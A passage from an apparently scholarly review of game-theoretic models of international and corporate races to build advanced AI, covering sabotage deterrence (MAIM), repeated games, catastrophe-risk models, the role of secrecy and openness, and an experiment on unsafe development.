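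Whether the resulting crisis is a game of chicken depends on what the threatening state would do if its threat failed. Suppose it values a balance of power at 5, domination by its rival at 0 and a war at −10. If sabotage is certain to stop the project, the state prefers sabotage to standing aside as long as the chance of starting a war is below one in three. The threat is then credible, meaning that the state would want to carry it out, and the rival does best to halt. If the chance of war is higher, the threatening state would rather be dominated than attack. If the rival would also rather halt than fight, the crisis is a game of chicken, and the outcome depends on who seems less likely to back down. If sabotage has only an even chance of stopping the project, the threat is credible only while the chance of war is below one in five.

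MAIM therefore works best when the crisis is not a game of chicken. The threatening state has to prefer risking war to being dominated, while the racing state has to prefer halting to risking war. Wildeford and Delaney identify and question both premises in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, taking China as the threatening state and the United States as the racing state. The 2018 US nuclear posture review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might rather risk American domination than a nuclear response.

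The United States might not give way either. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which it promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects its data centres and hides its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on limits. Promising retaliation is also a typical move in chicken. It is meant to make China back down, but China could promise just as firmly to attack, and then neither state could easily retreat.

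Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argue that the threat of sabotage isn't credible. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent it. The three fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so anxiously that misperception becomes very likely.

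They also doubt that even a credible threat would deter a determined racer. If sabotage is the only punishment, a state may as well carry on, because halting would end its programme anyway and the sabotage might fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that AI projects are easier to disrupt than this suggests. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined racer. Protecting a project takes resources away from research, so the threat slows the racer even if nobody carries it out. If the racer ignores milder measures, its rivals also learn how far it is willing to go.

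Their answer is more convincing if the threat covers only the most dangerous kind of research. A state that gives up an intelligence recursion can then keep its data centres and go on using AI for other purposes, so it has something to lose by provoking an attack. If the threat covers all advanced AI, a state loses nearly as much by halting as it would from sabotage, and the RAND objection still applies.

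A narrow threat requires states to recognise a recursion early enough to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years from its start to superintelligence, but one of their critics, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence, such as a clear red line and a credible commitment to respond, and finds that its current form doesn't meet them.

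Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ambiguous threats can also deter. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival seems eager to find out exactly how destructive that would be. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that poor intelligence and false alarms are dangers of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce them through communication and verification. Those measures would help, but MAIM's threats could undermine them, because a government that has promised to attack may find it harder to wait when the evidence is unclear.

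### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium, based on the forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. In that case, there would be no single moment when a state could gain absolute domination. The greater danger would be a series of separate threats, such as AI-designed pathogens, cyberattacks and systems that escape control. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little against most of these.

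Under this plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI programmes and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its society more resilient by dispersing and protecting data centres, strengthening cybersecurity and preparing essential services to keep running during a disruption. Frelinger and Mueller also rely on resilience, and on new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

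Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace, because it relies on a standing threat to strike first and not on the ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is about preemption, but say that sabotage can discourage a state from racing without a threat of retaliation, and even if nobody can tell who was responsible.

Mazarr asks both countries to refrain from attacks and from using AI to subjugate others. Both would go on developing AI, so the plan could calm a crisis over sabotage without ending the race. It might make racing safer for a state that wanted to dominate, because rivals would find it harder to disable a well-protected data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The case for protection is stronger if progress is gradual, since a protected project then would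 not give anyone sudden control over everyone else. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change the situation.

### Would a state give way?

An AI race is a game of chicken only if a state would yield once it was convinced that its rival wouldn't. A driver who swerves avoids the crash, but a state that drops out of an AI race loses the race and can still suffer a disaster caused by its rival's system.

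*Strategic Preemption* uses this difference to argue that the logic of nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to AGI. Suppose that a nuclear first strike costs 1 to mount and has an 80 percent chance of success, while a state that waits stays safe. If failure would cost 9, the prize must be worth at least 3.5 to justify the strike. If failure would cost 90, the prize must be worth almost 24. If deploying AGI had the same upfront cost and chance of success, a state would do it for a prize of only 1.25, whether failure would cost 9 or 90.

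This result assumes that the rival's system is equally dangerous whether or not the other state stays in the race. If the rival would spend more time on safety once the other state dropped out, dropping out would reduce the danger to both. The severity of a disaster would then affect the decision, and a severe enough one could make dropping out worthwhile.

Whether the race is a game of chicken also depends on how bad it would be to come second. With c1 at 1, c2 at 4 and x at 0.25, the race is chicken only if first place is worth between 4 and 12 more than second. A government that equates defeat with subjugation may put the gap above 12, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" when they warn that officials might tolerate a serious risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

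Second place might be bearable. James Fearon argues, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AGI is unlikely to let a state wipe out a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or to provide a perfect defence against them. Even a much stronger country could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. But a government that accepted this argument would also have less reason to want to win. If the gap fell below 4 in the example, the temptation to race alone would disappear too, and the game would be harmony.

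Governments may also trust their own engineers more than their rival's. Suppose a government puts the danger of racing alone at 1, but the danger of letting its rival race alone at 3. Its payoff for yielding (S) falls from 3 to 1, while mutual racing is still worth 2, so it won't yield. If both governments think this way, each believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Preemption* calls this extra motive to race a "saviour premium". Because it grows with the harm a disaster would do, the people most worried about AI may be the least willing to leave its development to someone else.

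A state might yield more readily if it trusted the winner not to exploit the victory. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts earlier models in which a defender tries to show that it is willing to fight. In the new version, a state that may gain a decisive advantage tries to convince an uncertain rival that it would not use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. In a game of chicken, the leading state would have to convince its rival both that it could not be stopped and that it would be harmless after winning. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such assurances would work. They say that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example.

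A leader that halts under threat of sabotage doesn't have to rely on such a promise. Its rival has not won, and the two may reach a balance of power that both can accept, an outcome closer to R than to S. Yielding is therefore more plausible in a crisis over sabotage than in the race itself. But Wildeford and Delaney warn that American politicians might see negotiating under a Chinese threat as giving in to blackmail, which could prevent a settlement even if one would leave the United States better off.

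## Repeated choices and the incentive to move first

In most of the games so far, each state chooses once. Real governments choose again every year, and a state that races today may be worse off later, when its rival stops holding back. This gives a state a reason for restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as the two states will choose again. But a race to AGI might end as soon as one side wins, leaving the other no chance to respond.

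### Cooperation without a last round

Suppose two states play Simpson's arms race every year. Racing alone is worth +50, mutual restraint −10 and mutual racing −50, and after each round there is a 90 percent chance of another. Both states follow grim trigger, a strategy in which each restrains until the other races and then races forever.

The game lasts ten rounds on average, so two states that keep choosing restraint can each expect a total of −100. A state that races in the first round gets +50, then −50 in each of the remaining rounds, of which there are nine on average, for an expected total of −400. Racing first would give a higher expected total than restraint only if the chance of another round were below 60 percent.

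According to the folk theorem, players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known end. Abraham and colleagues cite a 1986 version by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, not that it will happen. Racing in every round is still an equilibrium, because a state gains nothing by being the only one to hold back. Repetition therefore leaves states with much the same problem as an assurance game, in which players have to reach the better of two equilibria.

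Repetition can't sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma if both states know which round is the last. If it is the tenth, neither can punish the other afterwards, so both race in it. Since they will race in round ten anyway, neither can be deterred from racing in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players don't always follow this reasoning, as Flood and Dresher's two colleagues showed in 1950. It also requires each round to be a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in the last round, so restraint can last through every round.

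The standoff in Cyprus looks like a game without a known end, since either side can retaliate tomorrow for what the other does today. But there is little evidence that the threat of retaliation keeps the peace. Lindley instead credits the buffer zone and Turkey's military superiority, and Smith and colleagues rejected tit for tat as an explanation of how Greece and Turkey behave.

### A race that can end in any round

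Abraham and colleagues adapt the repeated game to a race that ends when AGI arrives. In each round, AGI has a probability p of not arriving. If it arrives, the states get the payoffs of the one-shot RAND model. If it doesn't, each state gets an interim payoff from the AI it has built so far, and they play again. The interim payoff is C if both showed restraint, D if both raced, and F for a state that raced alone.

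If both states follow grim trigger, restraint holds when

c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)g + p(F − D).

The left side is what a state loses by racing. The state brings on the shared danger, c, and gives up the difference between C and D in every round that passes without AGI. The expected number of such rounds is p/(1 − p). The right side is what the state gains in the single round before its rival responds. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives in that round and the extra speed is worth g. Otherwise, the state gets F for that round instead of the D it will get later.

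Let g = 2 and c = 1, as in the original example, so that a single round with AGI at stake is a prisoner's dilemma. Let C = 2, D = 1 and F = 3.

| Chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a round (p) | Expected rounds without AGI | Loss from racing | Gain from racing | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Break-even |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2 | No |

Only the threat of punishment sustains restraint here. If each state had to pick one pace and keep to it until AGI arrived, a state with these payoffs would race against a restrained rival at every value of p. As p approaches zero, the condition reduces to c > g, the threshold in the one-shot game.

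The result also depends on C being larger than D, and Abraham and colleagues estimate neither. Mutual restraint might be better in the meantime if racing wastes money or causes accidents, but faster development could also bring useful products and medicines sooner. If we swap the two values, so that C is 1 and D is 2, restraint fails at every value of p, and a longer wait makes it less attractive because the states do better by racing in each extra round.

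In practice, a round is the time a state needs to notice that its rival is racing and respond. Suppose that the p of 0.2 in the table is the chance of getting through a year without AGI. If the states could respond within three months, the chance of getting through a round without AGI would be about 0.67, and each interim payoff would be a quarter as large. A state that raced would then lose 1.5 and gain only 1.0, so restraint would hold even though AGI was just as close. Abraham and colleagues point out more generally that punishment works only if states can detect racing.

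In their model, a state that races alone for a round loses its lead as soon as its rival starts racing too. This may make restraint look easier to sustain than it is, because a real head start could last, which would make cheating more attractive.

### Is the end getting closer?

Abraham and colleagues hold p fixed, but acknowledge that the chance of AGI may change as knowledge accumulates. The best recent evidence on the pace of progress is an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR found that the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which amounts to roughly two years of progress in one. METR attributes most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI rather than to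 faster growth in computing power.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The benchmarks may overstate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check, but the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw nothing that would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion.

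Earlier measures also suggested that AI progress was accelerating. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.5 months, compared with an earlier estimate of 7 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up around the time models trained to reason at length arrived, although one of its four measures shows no acceleration.

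All this suggests that p is falling, but we can't infer from a growth rate alone how far away AGI is. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away. If AGI followed quickly, p for a year-long round could already be below one half. Someone who expects many more obstacles could accept METR's findings and still put p at 0.9.

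The size of the effect depends on the starting value of p. If the chance of AGI arriving at any given moment doubles, p for a round is squared. A p of 0.9 falls to 0.81, still well above the level restraint requires, but a p of 0.6 falls to 0.36, which is too low. With the payoffs in the table, a doubling causes a race only if p was between 0.5 and about 0.71 beforehand.

Restraint could also break down well before p falls. Suppose both states know that p will drop from 0.9 to 0.2 in five years and stay there. They will race from then on whatever they do now, so in the year before the drop, neither can preserve future restraint by holding back. As with a known last round, the same reasoning then applies to each earlier year, so both should race immediately. A confident forecast of AGI, shared by both governments, could therefore start a race years before the technology is near. Uncertainty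 about the date would make restraint easier to sustain.

### When a shared disaster cancels out

As AGI gets very close, each state's choice becomes whether to deploy a system before its rival does. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, analyses this final stage. The paper is the first version of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which followed in May 2026. Let V be the value of winning, π the probability that the system is safe, K the loss to each state in a disaster and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

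- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)K − I
- Coming second: −(1 − π)K

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)K, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large K is.

Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Deploying it lowers a state's payoff by 1, winning the prize raises it by 2, and a disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 9. The expected payoff is −1.2 for deploying first and −1.8 for coming second, so each state rushes to deploy even though it expects a loss.

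Tan's suicide region is the range of prizes for which this happens, here from 1.25 to 3.5. Above that range, deploying is worthwhile despite the danger. If the loss from a disaster were 90, the region would extend to almost 24. The 2026 version adds the general result that the region widens as the possible loss grows. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which presents the argument for a policy audience, places the United States and China in the region already, arguing that both understand the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first.

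Tan infers that a "warning shot", such as a financial crash or a power failure caused by AI, would not slow the race by itself. It would raise governments' estimates of K, but K cancels. An accident might also change their estimates of π, which does not cancel completely, because a winner enjoys the prize only if its system is safe. If both governments lowered their estimate of the chance of safety from 80 percent to 40, the smallest prize worth rushing for would double to 2.5, so with a prize of 2 each would rather come second.

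The paper describes a game in continuous time, but the result comes from comparing two payoffs at the moment of deployment, as the revised version acknowledges. That comparison leaves out the possibility that both states wait. Under Tan's formula for safety research, spending twice as long on it would raise the chance of a safe system from 80 to 96 percent. If both states waited that long and then had an even chance of deploying first, each could expect a payoff of +0.1 in the example with a prize of 2 and a loss of 9, compared with −1.2 or −1.8 from rushing.

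Whether the danger cancels depends on how the rival would respond to restraint. Suppose a state thinks that, if it holds back, its rival will do the same with probability k, and that mutual restraint is worth 0. Holding back is then better than deploying first if

k(1 − π)K > πV − I.

When k is zero, K drops out, which is Tan's result. When k is above zero, a state can reduce the danger by holding back, and a larger disaster makes restraint easier to justify. In the example, k has to exceed one in three to justify restraint if the loss from a disaster is 9, but only one in thirty if the loss is 90.

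This explains how Tan and the advocates of the assurance argument can start from the same shared danger and reach opposite conclusions. The assurance argument allows k to be above zero, while Tan assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless. The revised paper contrasts its model of a race already under way with Abraham and colleagues' model of states that have yet to choose whether to race. But states can change course during a race, and the fact that both are racing now doesn't show what either would do if the other visibly stopped.

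### Restraint that a rival can see

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Racing to Ruin* how one side's decision to stop can lead the other to stop. In their model of two competing firms, the same one behind the earlier results on trust, stopping is permanent. Once one firm has stopped, only the other can push the technology further. Beyond a certain level, the extra danger outweighs the extra profit even for a firm without an active competitor, so the remaining firm stops too. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, and both know that they are rational, neither goes past that level. In the terms used above, k is 1, and no treaty or threat is needed. But if a firm learns of the other's stop only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, and racing until disaster strikes can again be an equilibrium.

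Governments can restart a programme that they have halted. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this by letting two firms choose any speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. In the model, safety research advances at a constant speed, slower than a full race. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced firm's technology goes beyond what safety research can handle. The paper calls keeping level with safety research "pacing", after a call in September 2026 by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to pace the frontier of AI development.

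To see which games this model contains, suppose first that each firm must make one permanent choice between pacing and racing. The table uses values from one of the paper's examples, in which safety advances at half the maximum speed, but keeps the risk constant once technology is ahead of safety.

| Rate of disaster when technology is ahead of safety | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
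| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Assurance |

The boundaries stay at 0.5 and 1 when the firms can watch each other and adjust their speed, but the outcomes change. Below 0.5, the firms race, and lasting restraint is not an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, where a one-time choice would be a prisoner's dilemma, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but always racing is not, because a firm in the lead can sometimes gain by slowing down for a while.

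In the middle range, grim trigger can sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing. The firms don't need extra patience, because a firm that cheats gains nothing before its rival responds. As its rounds get shorter, the RAND condition behaves the same way.

Higher risk therefore favours restraint in this model, as do faster safety research and greater patience. Tan, by contrast, finds that a larger disaster has no deterrent effect. The results differ mainly because Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line. A firm that gets ahead earns more, but its rival survives and can respond by speeding up. A state that won a decisive advantage could prevent its rival from responding. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but this would be true only if each country could still retaliate after falling behind.

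The model also assumes that safety research keeps advancing at the same speed while the firms pause. If researchers need the newest systems to learn how to control them, a pause would slow safety research too and achieve less. When technology is already ahead of safety, the risk continues during a pause until safety catches up. If safety is too far behind, the firms do better to keep racing.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can develop a model internally for some time before anyone else sees it. A firm that secretly abandons pacing builds up a lead during this delay, and keeps it after its rival finds out and starts racing. With the values in the table, pacing can survive a delay of up to 0.09 units of time if the rate of disaster is 0.6, up to 0.35 if it is 0.8, and up to 0.61 if it is 0.9. Above a rate of 1, pacing can survive any delay, because a firm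 would not want to race even if its rival never responded.

METR's assessment suggests how much AI progress outsiders can miss. As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that progress has not sped up, apart from a single jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. METR needed 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff to measure it, and neither the United States nor China gives the other similar access.

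Openness can also help rivals in a race. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's published report. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish says that publishing what is speeding up AI development could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Inspectors could avoid this problem by confirming how fast a rival was moving without revealing how.

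Tan raises a different worry, which such inspectors would not remove. Reliable monitoring would calm a race while both states were far from AGI, because each could see that the other was not about to win. Near the end, however, a state that learned through monitoring that its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own to avoid losing everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same news would also make the state speed up, but it would still have time to slow down again.

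## Unequal rivals and hidden information

Most of the models so far describe two identical states that know each other's position and can only race or hold back. Real rivals are rarely equal, hide much of their work, and can choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) includes all three features in an early model of a race to powerful AI. It finds that a race can become more dangerous when the rivals learn more about each other.

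In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

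The table applies their formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1. A larger µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

| Range of capability (µ) | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell when cutting corners would help it, so it settles on one moderate or high level of safety. Once teams know their own capabilities, weak teams take more risks to compensate, and strong teams can take fewer. A reckless team is then likely to win only if its rival is also weak.

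When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, because the other team could overtake a more careful leader and would find it worth the risk. If the teams are level, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so neither takes any precautions. As µ grows, the two teams remain fairly likely to be close in capability but become much less likely both to be weak, so openness is more dangerous than secrecy in the lower rows of the table.

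Openness can be safer if the rivals are less hostile. With µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 42 percent when both teams' capabilities are public and 56 percent when each team knows only its own. Extra competitors usually raise the risk. With µ at 2, enmity at 1 and public capabilities, going from two teams to five raises it from 42 to 67 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar effect among firms, where splitting a fixed pool of resources among more competitors shifts spending from safety to speed.

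### When openness helps

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, so two evenly matched teams abandon all precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) include luck in their model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by taking fewer precautions.

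When states learn about their rivals, those that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information about capabilities is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), explains that under secrecy a weak state never learns that it has effectively no chance of winning, so it keeps taking risks. In that draft, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, races are safest when states don't know even their own capabilities. But governments can hardly choose that ignorance, so the useful comparison is between secrecy and openness.

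The case for monitoring therefore depends partly on what inspections would reveal. Inspections that revealed a wide gap between two AI programmes would probably calm the race. If they revealed a near tie, and each government thought a slight lead would settle the outcome, both might become less careful.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser's precautions matter more to overall safety. This is because the loser is likely to be the weaker state, which takes fewer precautions, and because each state can leave part of the safety work to the other. In the two-move models, a dangerous second project could give a state a reason to stay out of the race, but states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model can only choose how careful to be.

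### When a laggard gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when the state that is behind will use a technology it doesn't yet understand. In their model, two states gain knowledge over time. At each step, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The first successful deployment wins the race, but an unsuccessful one can cause a disaster that harms both states. Victory is worth 0, defeat −e and disaster −1.

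Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 percent chance of losing anyway. Waiting is worth −e, where e is its enmity, and deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.6e, so it should deploy if its enmity is above 0.25. If its chance of winning is only 5 percent and the risk of disaster is unchanged, its enmity has to be above two-thirds. A laggard is therefore most dangerous when it has high enmity and still has a reasonable chance of winning.

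In the full model, the laggard may also catch up, which gives it a reason to wait. A state that has caught up can get the same performance from a version it understands better. Stafford and colleagues find that a close race is therefore safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, an unequal race is safer, because the laggard doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up.

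The leader can make an unequal race worse. If it expects the laggard to deploy recklessly, it may deploy early itself, partly to win and partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, neither state deploys its most powerful version of the technology before mastering it if each attempt carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both deploy it at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Further cuts would make disaster less likely, because both states would already be deploying the technology.

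The same thing can happen in the RAND model. With c at 3, the game is an assurance game, and two states that trust each other both restrain and get 6 each. If safety research cuts c to 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and both race and get 5 each. This is a reason to pursue larger improvements in safety, or to combine small ones with an agreement. The objection to small improvements is weaker when enmity is high, since bitter rivals may deploy the dangerous version anyway and would benefit from any improvement.

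### Four outcomes between unequal states

Roussel and colleagues return to a choice between two moves, racing and pausing, but allow one state to be ahead. Their model has four main variables:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and other resources.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
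- The cost of losing control, C, is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far capability and speed decide who wins.

Racing brings extra speed, but it also carries the 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins.

The model has four possible outcomes: both states race, both pause, either of these two results is stable, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. The table shows which values of C lead to each, if the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. The first column gives the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same move.

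| Leader's chance | Both race | Either is stable | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 70% | C below 2.6 | 2.6 to 4.9 | Never | Above 4.9 |
| 90% | C below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

The first row is the symmetric case, in which the game is a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or harmony, depending on C. As the gap widens, the leader has less reason to race, because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard has more to gain from extra speed. Once the leader's chance of winning passes about 79 percent, no value of C makes the outcome depend on trust.

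In the fourth outcome, the two states have different kinds of preferences. The matrix shows their payoffs when the leader's chance is 90 percent and C is 2, with the leader's payoff first.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.57, 0.18 |
| Leader races | 0.54, −0.27 | 0.47, −0.22 |

The leader has the preferences of harmony and pauses, because pausing is better for it whatever the laggard does. The laggard races, because its preferences are those of a prisoner's dilemma and racing is better for it whatever the leader does. Giving the game a single name would hide this difference, as it would for the two communities that voted on the Annan Plan. More trust wouldn't help, because the laggard already expects the leader to pause and prefers racing to a mutual pause, which would leave it with only a 10 percent chance of winning.

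As in the symmetric case, pausing here means slowing down, since a leader that pauses still has a 67 percent chance of beating a laggard that races. If pausing meant stopping, the laggard would be certain to win. The leader would then get −0.30 by pausing and 0.47 by racing, and both states would race. The model therefore gives reason to expect a confident leader to slow down, but not to observe a moratorium alone.

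Pausing can become more attractive without any change in C if the winner's advantage shrinks or σ rises. Between equal states, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 reduces the limits in the first row from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces them to 0.8 and 2.2. σ measures the role of luck, because one of the two states always wins in the formulas of Roussel and colleagues. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such uncertainty favours a pause. A high σ means that the race isn't decisive, so their result agrees with what Emery-Xu and colleagues found about decisive races, but it doesn't show how a state would behave if it suspected that nobody could build superintelligence.

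### Where the 15 percent comes from

Roussel and colleagues choose the 15 percent risk as a reasonable figure in light of several surveys, rather than calculating it. According to their summary, median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, while an older survey gave a 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. In the largest survey, about half or more of the researchers put the chance of catastrophe below 10 percent.

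Another limitation is that these surveys covered the long-term effects of advanced AI in general, while the model depends on how much riskier racing is than pausing. In the model, a careful project carries no risk. If it carried a 10 percent risk and a hasty one 15 percent, racing would add only 5 percentage points.

Changing the risk figure also changes how much speed a state gains by racing. The table shows what happens between equal states if the risk is 5 percent, first with the smaller speed gain that the formulas imply and then with the original gain.

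| Risk from racing | Speed gain | Both race | Either is stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Original | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 5% | Smaller | C below 2.9 | 2.9 to 5.2 | Above 5.2 |
| 5% | Original | C below 6.8 | 6.8 to 32 | Above 32 |

In the second row, a state that believes racing is less dangerous is, oddly, more willing to pause against a rival that races, because the model assumes that a less dangerous race is also slower. In the last row, where only the danger changes, a catastrophe has to be more than four times as bad as before to remove the temptation to race. The case for a pause is still strong for anyone who thinks extinction is hundreds of times worse than losing the race, but much weaker for a government that sees the two as comparable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit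 risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Two of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This is a reason to look closely at the paper's inputs, though it doesn't affect the algebra, which anyone can check. The paper says the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

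Roussel and colleagues argue that this room is growing because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. But in their model, C is the severity of a catastrophe, and the probability of one stays at 15 percent. Much of their evidence could reflect a belief that catastrophe has become more likely, which would change the speed gain as well as the danger.

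### An experiment on falling behind

People may not play these games as the models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. Paired participants each played a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

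Unsafe development also earned more in each round. The payoffs were T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so a single round was a deadlock. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied players split it. But the winner risked a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

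This risk changes which game the players face over a whole race. If each player must choose safe or unsafe development and keep to it, mutual safety is worth 59 on average and mutual unsafe development is worth 68 before allowing for setbacks. The game is a deadlock until the maximum risk passes about 13 percent, a prisoner's dilemma from there to about 51 percent, and an assurance game from there to about 92 percent.

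None of the three groups therefore played a prisoner's dilemma in this sense. The table also compares the players' behaviour with a simulation in which successful strategies spread by imitation. The predictions come from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by both original researchers.

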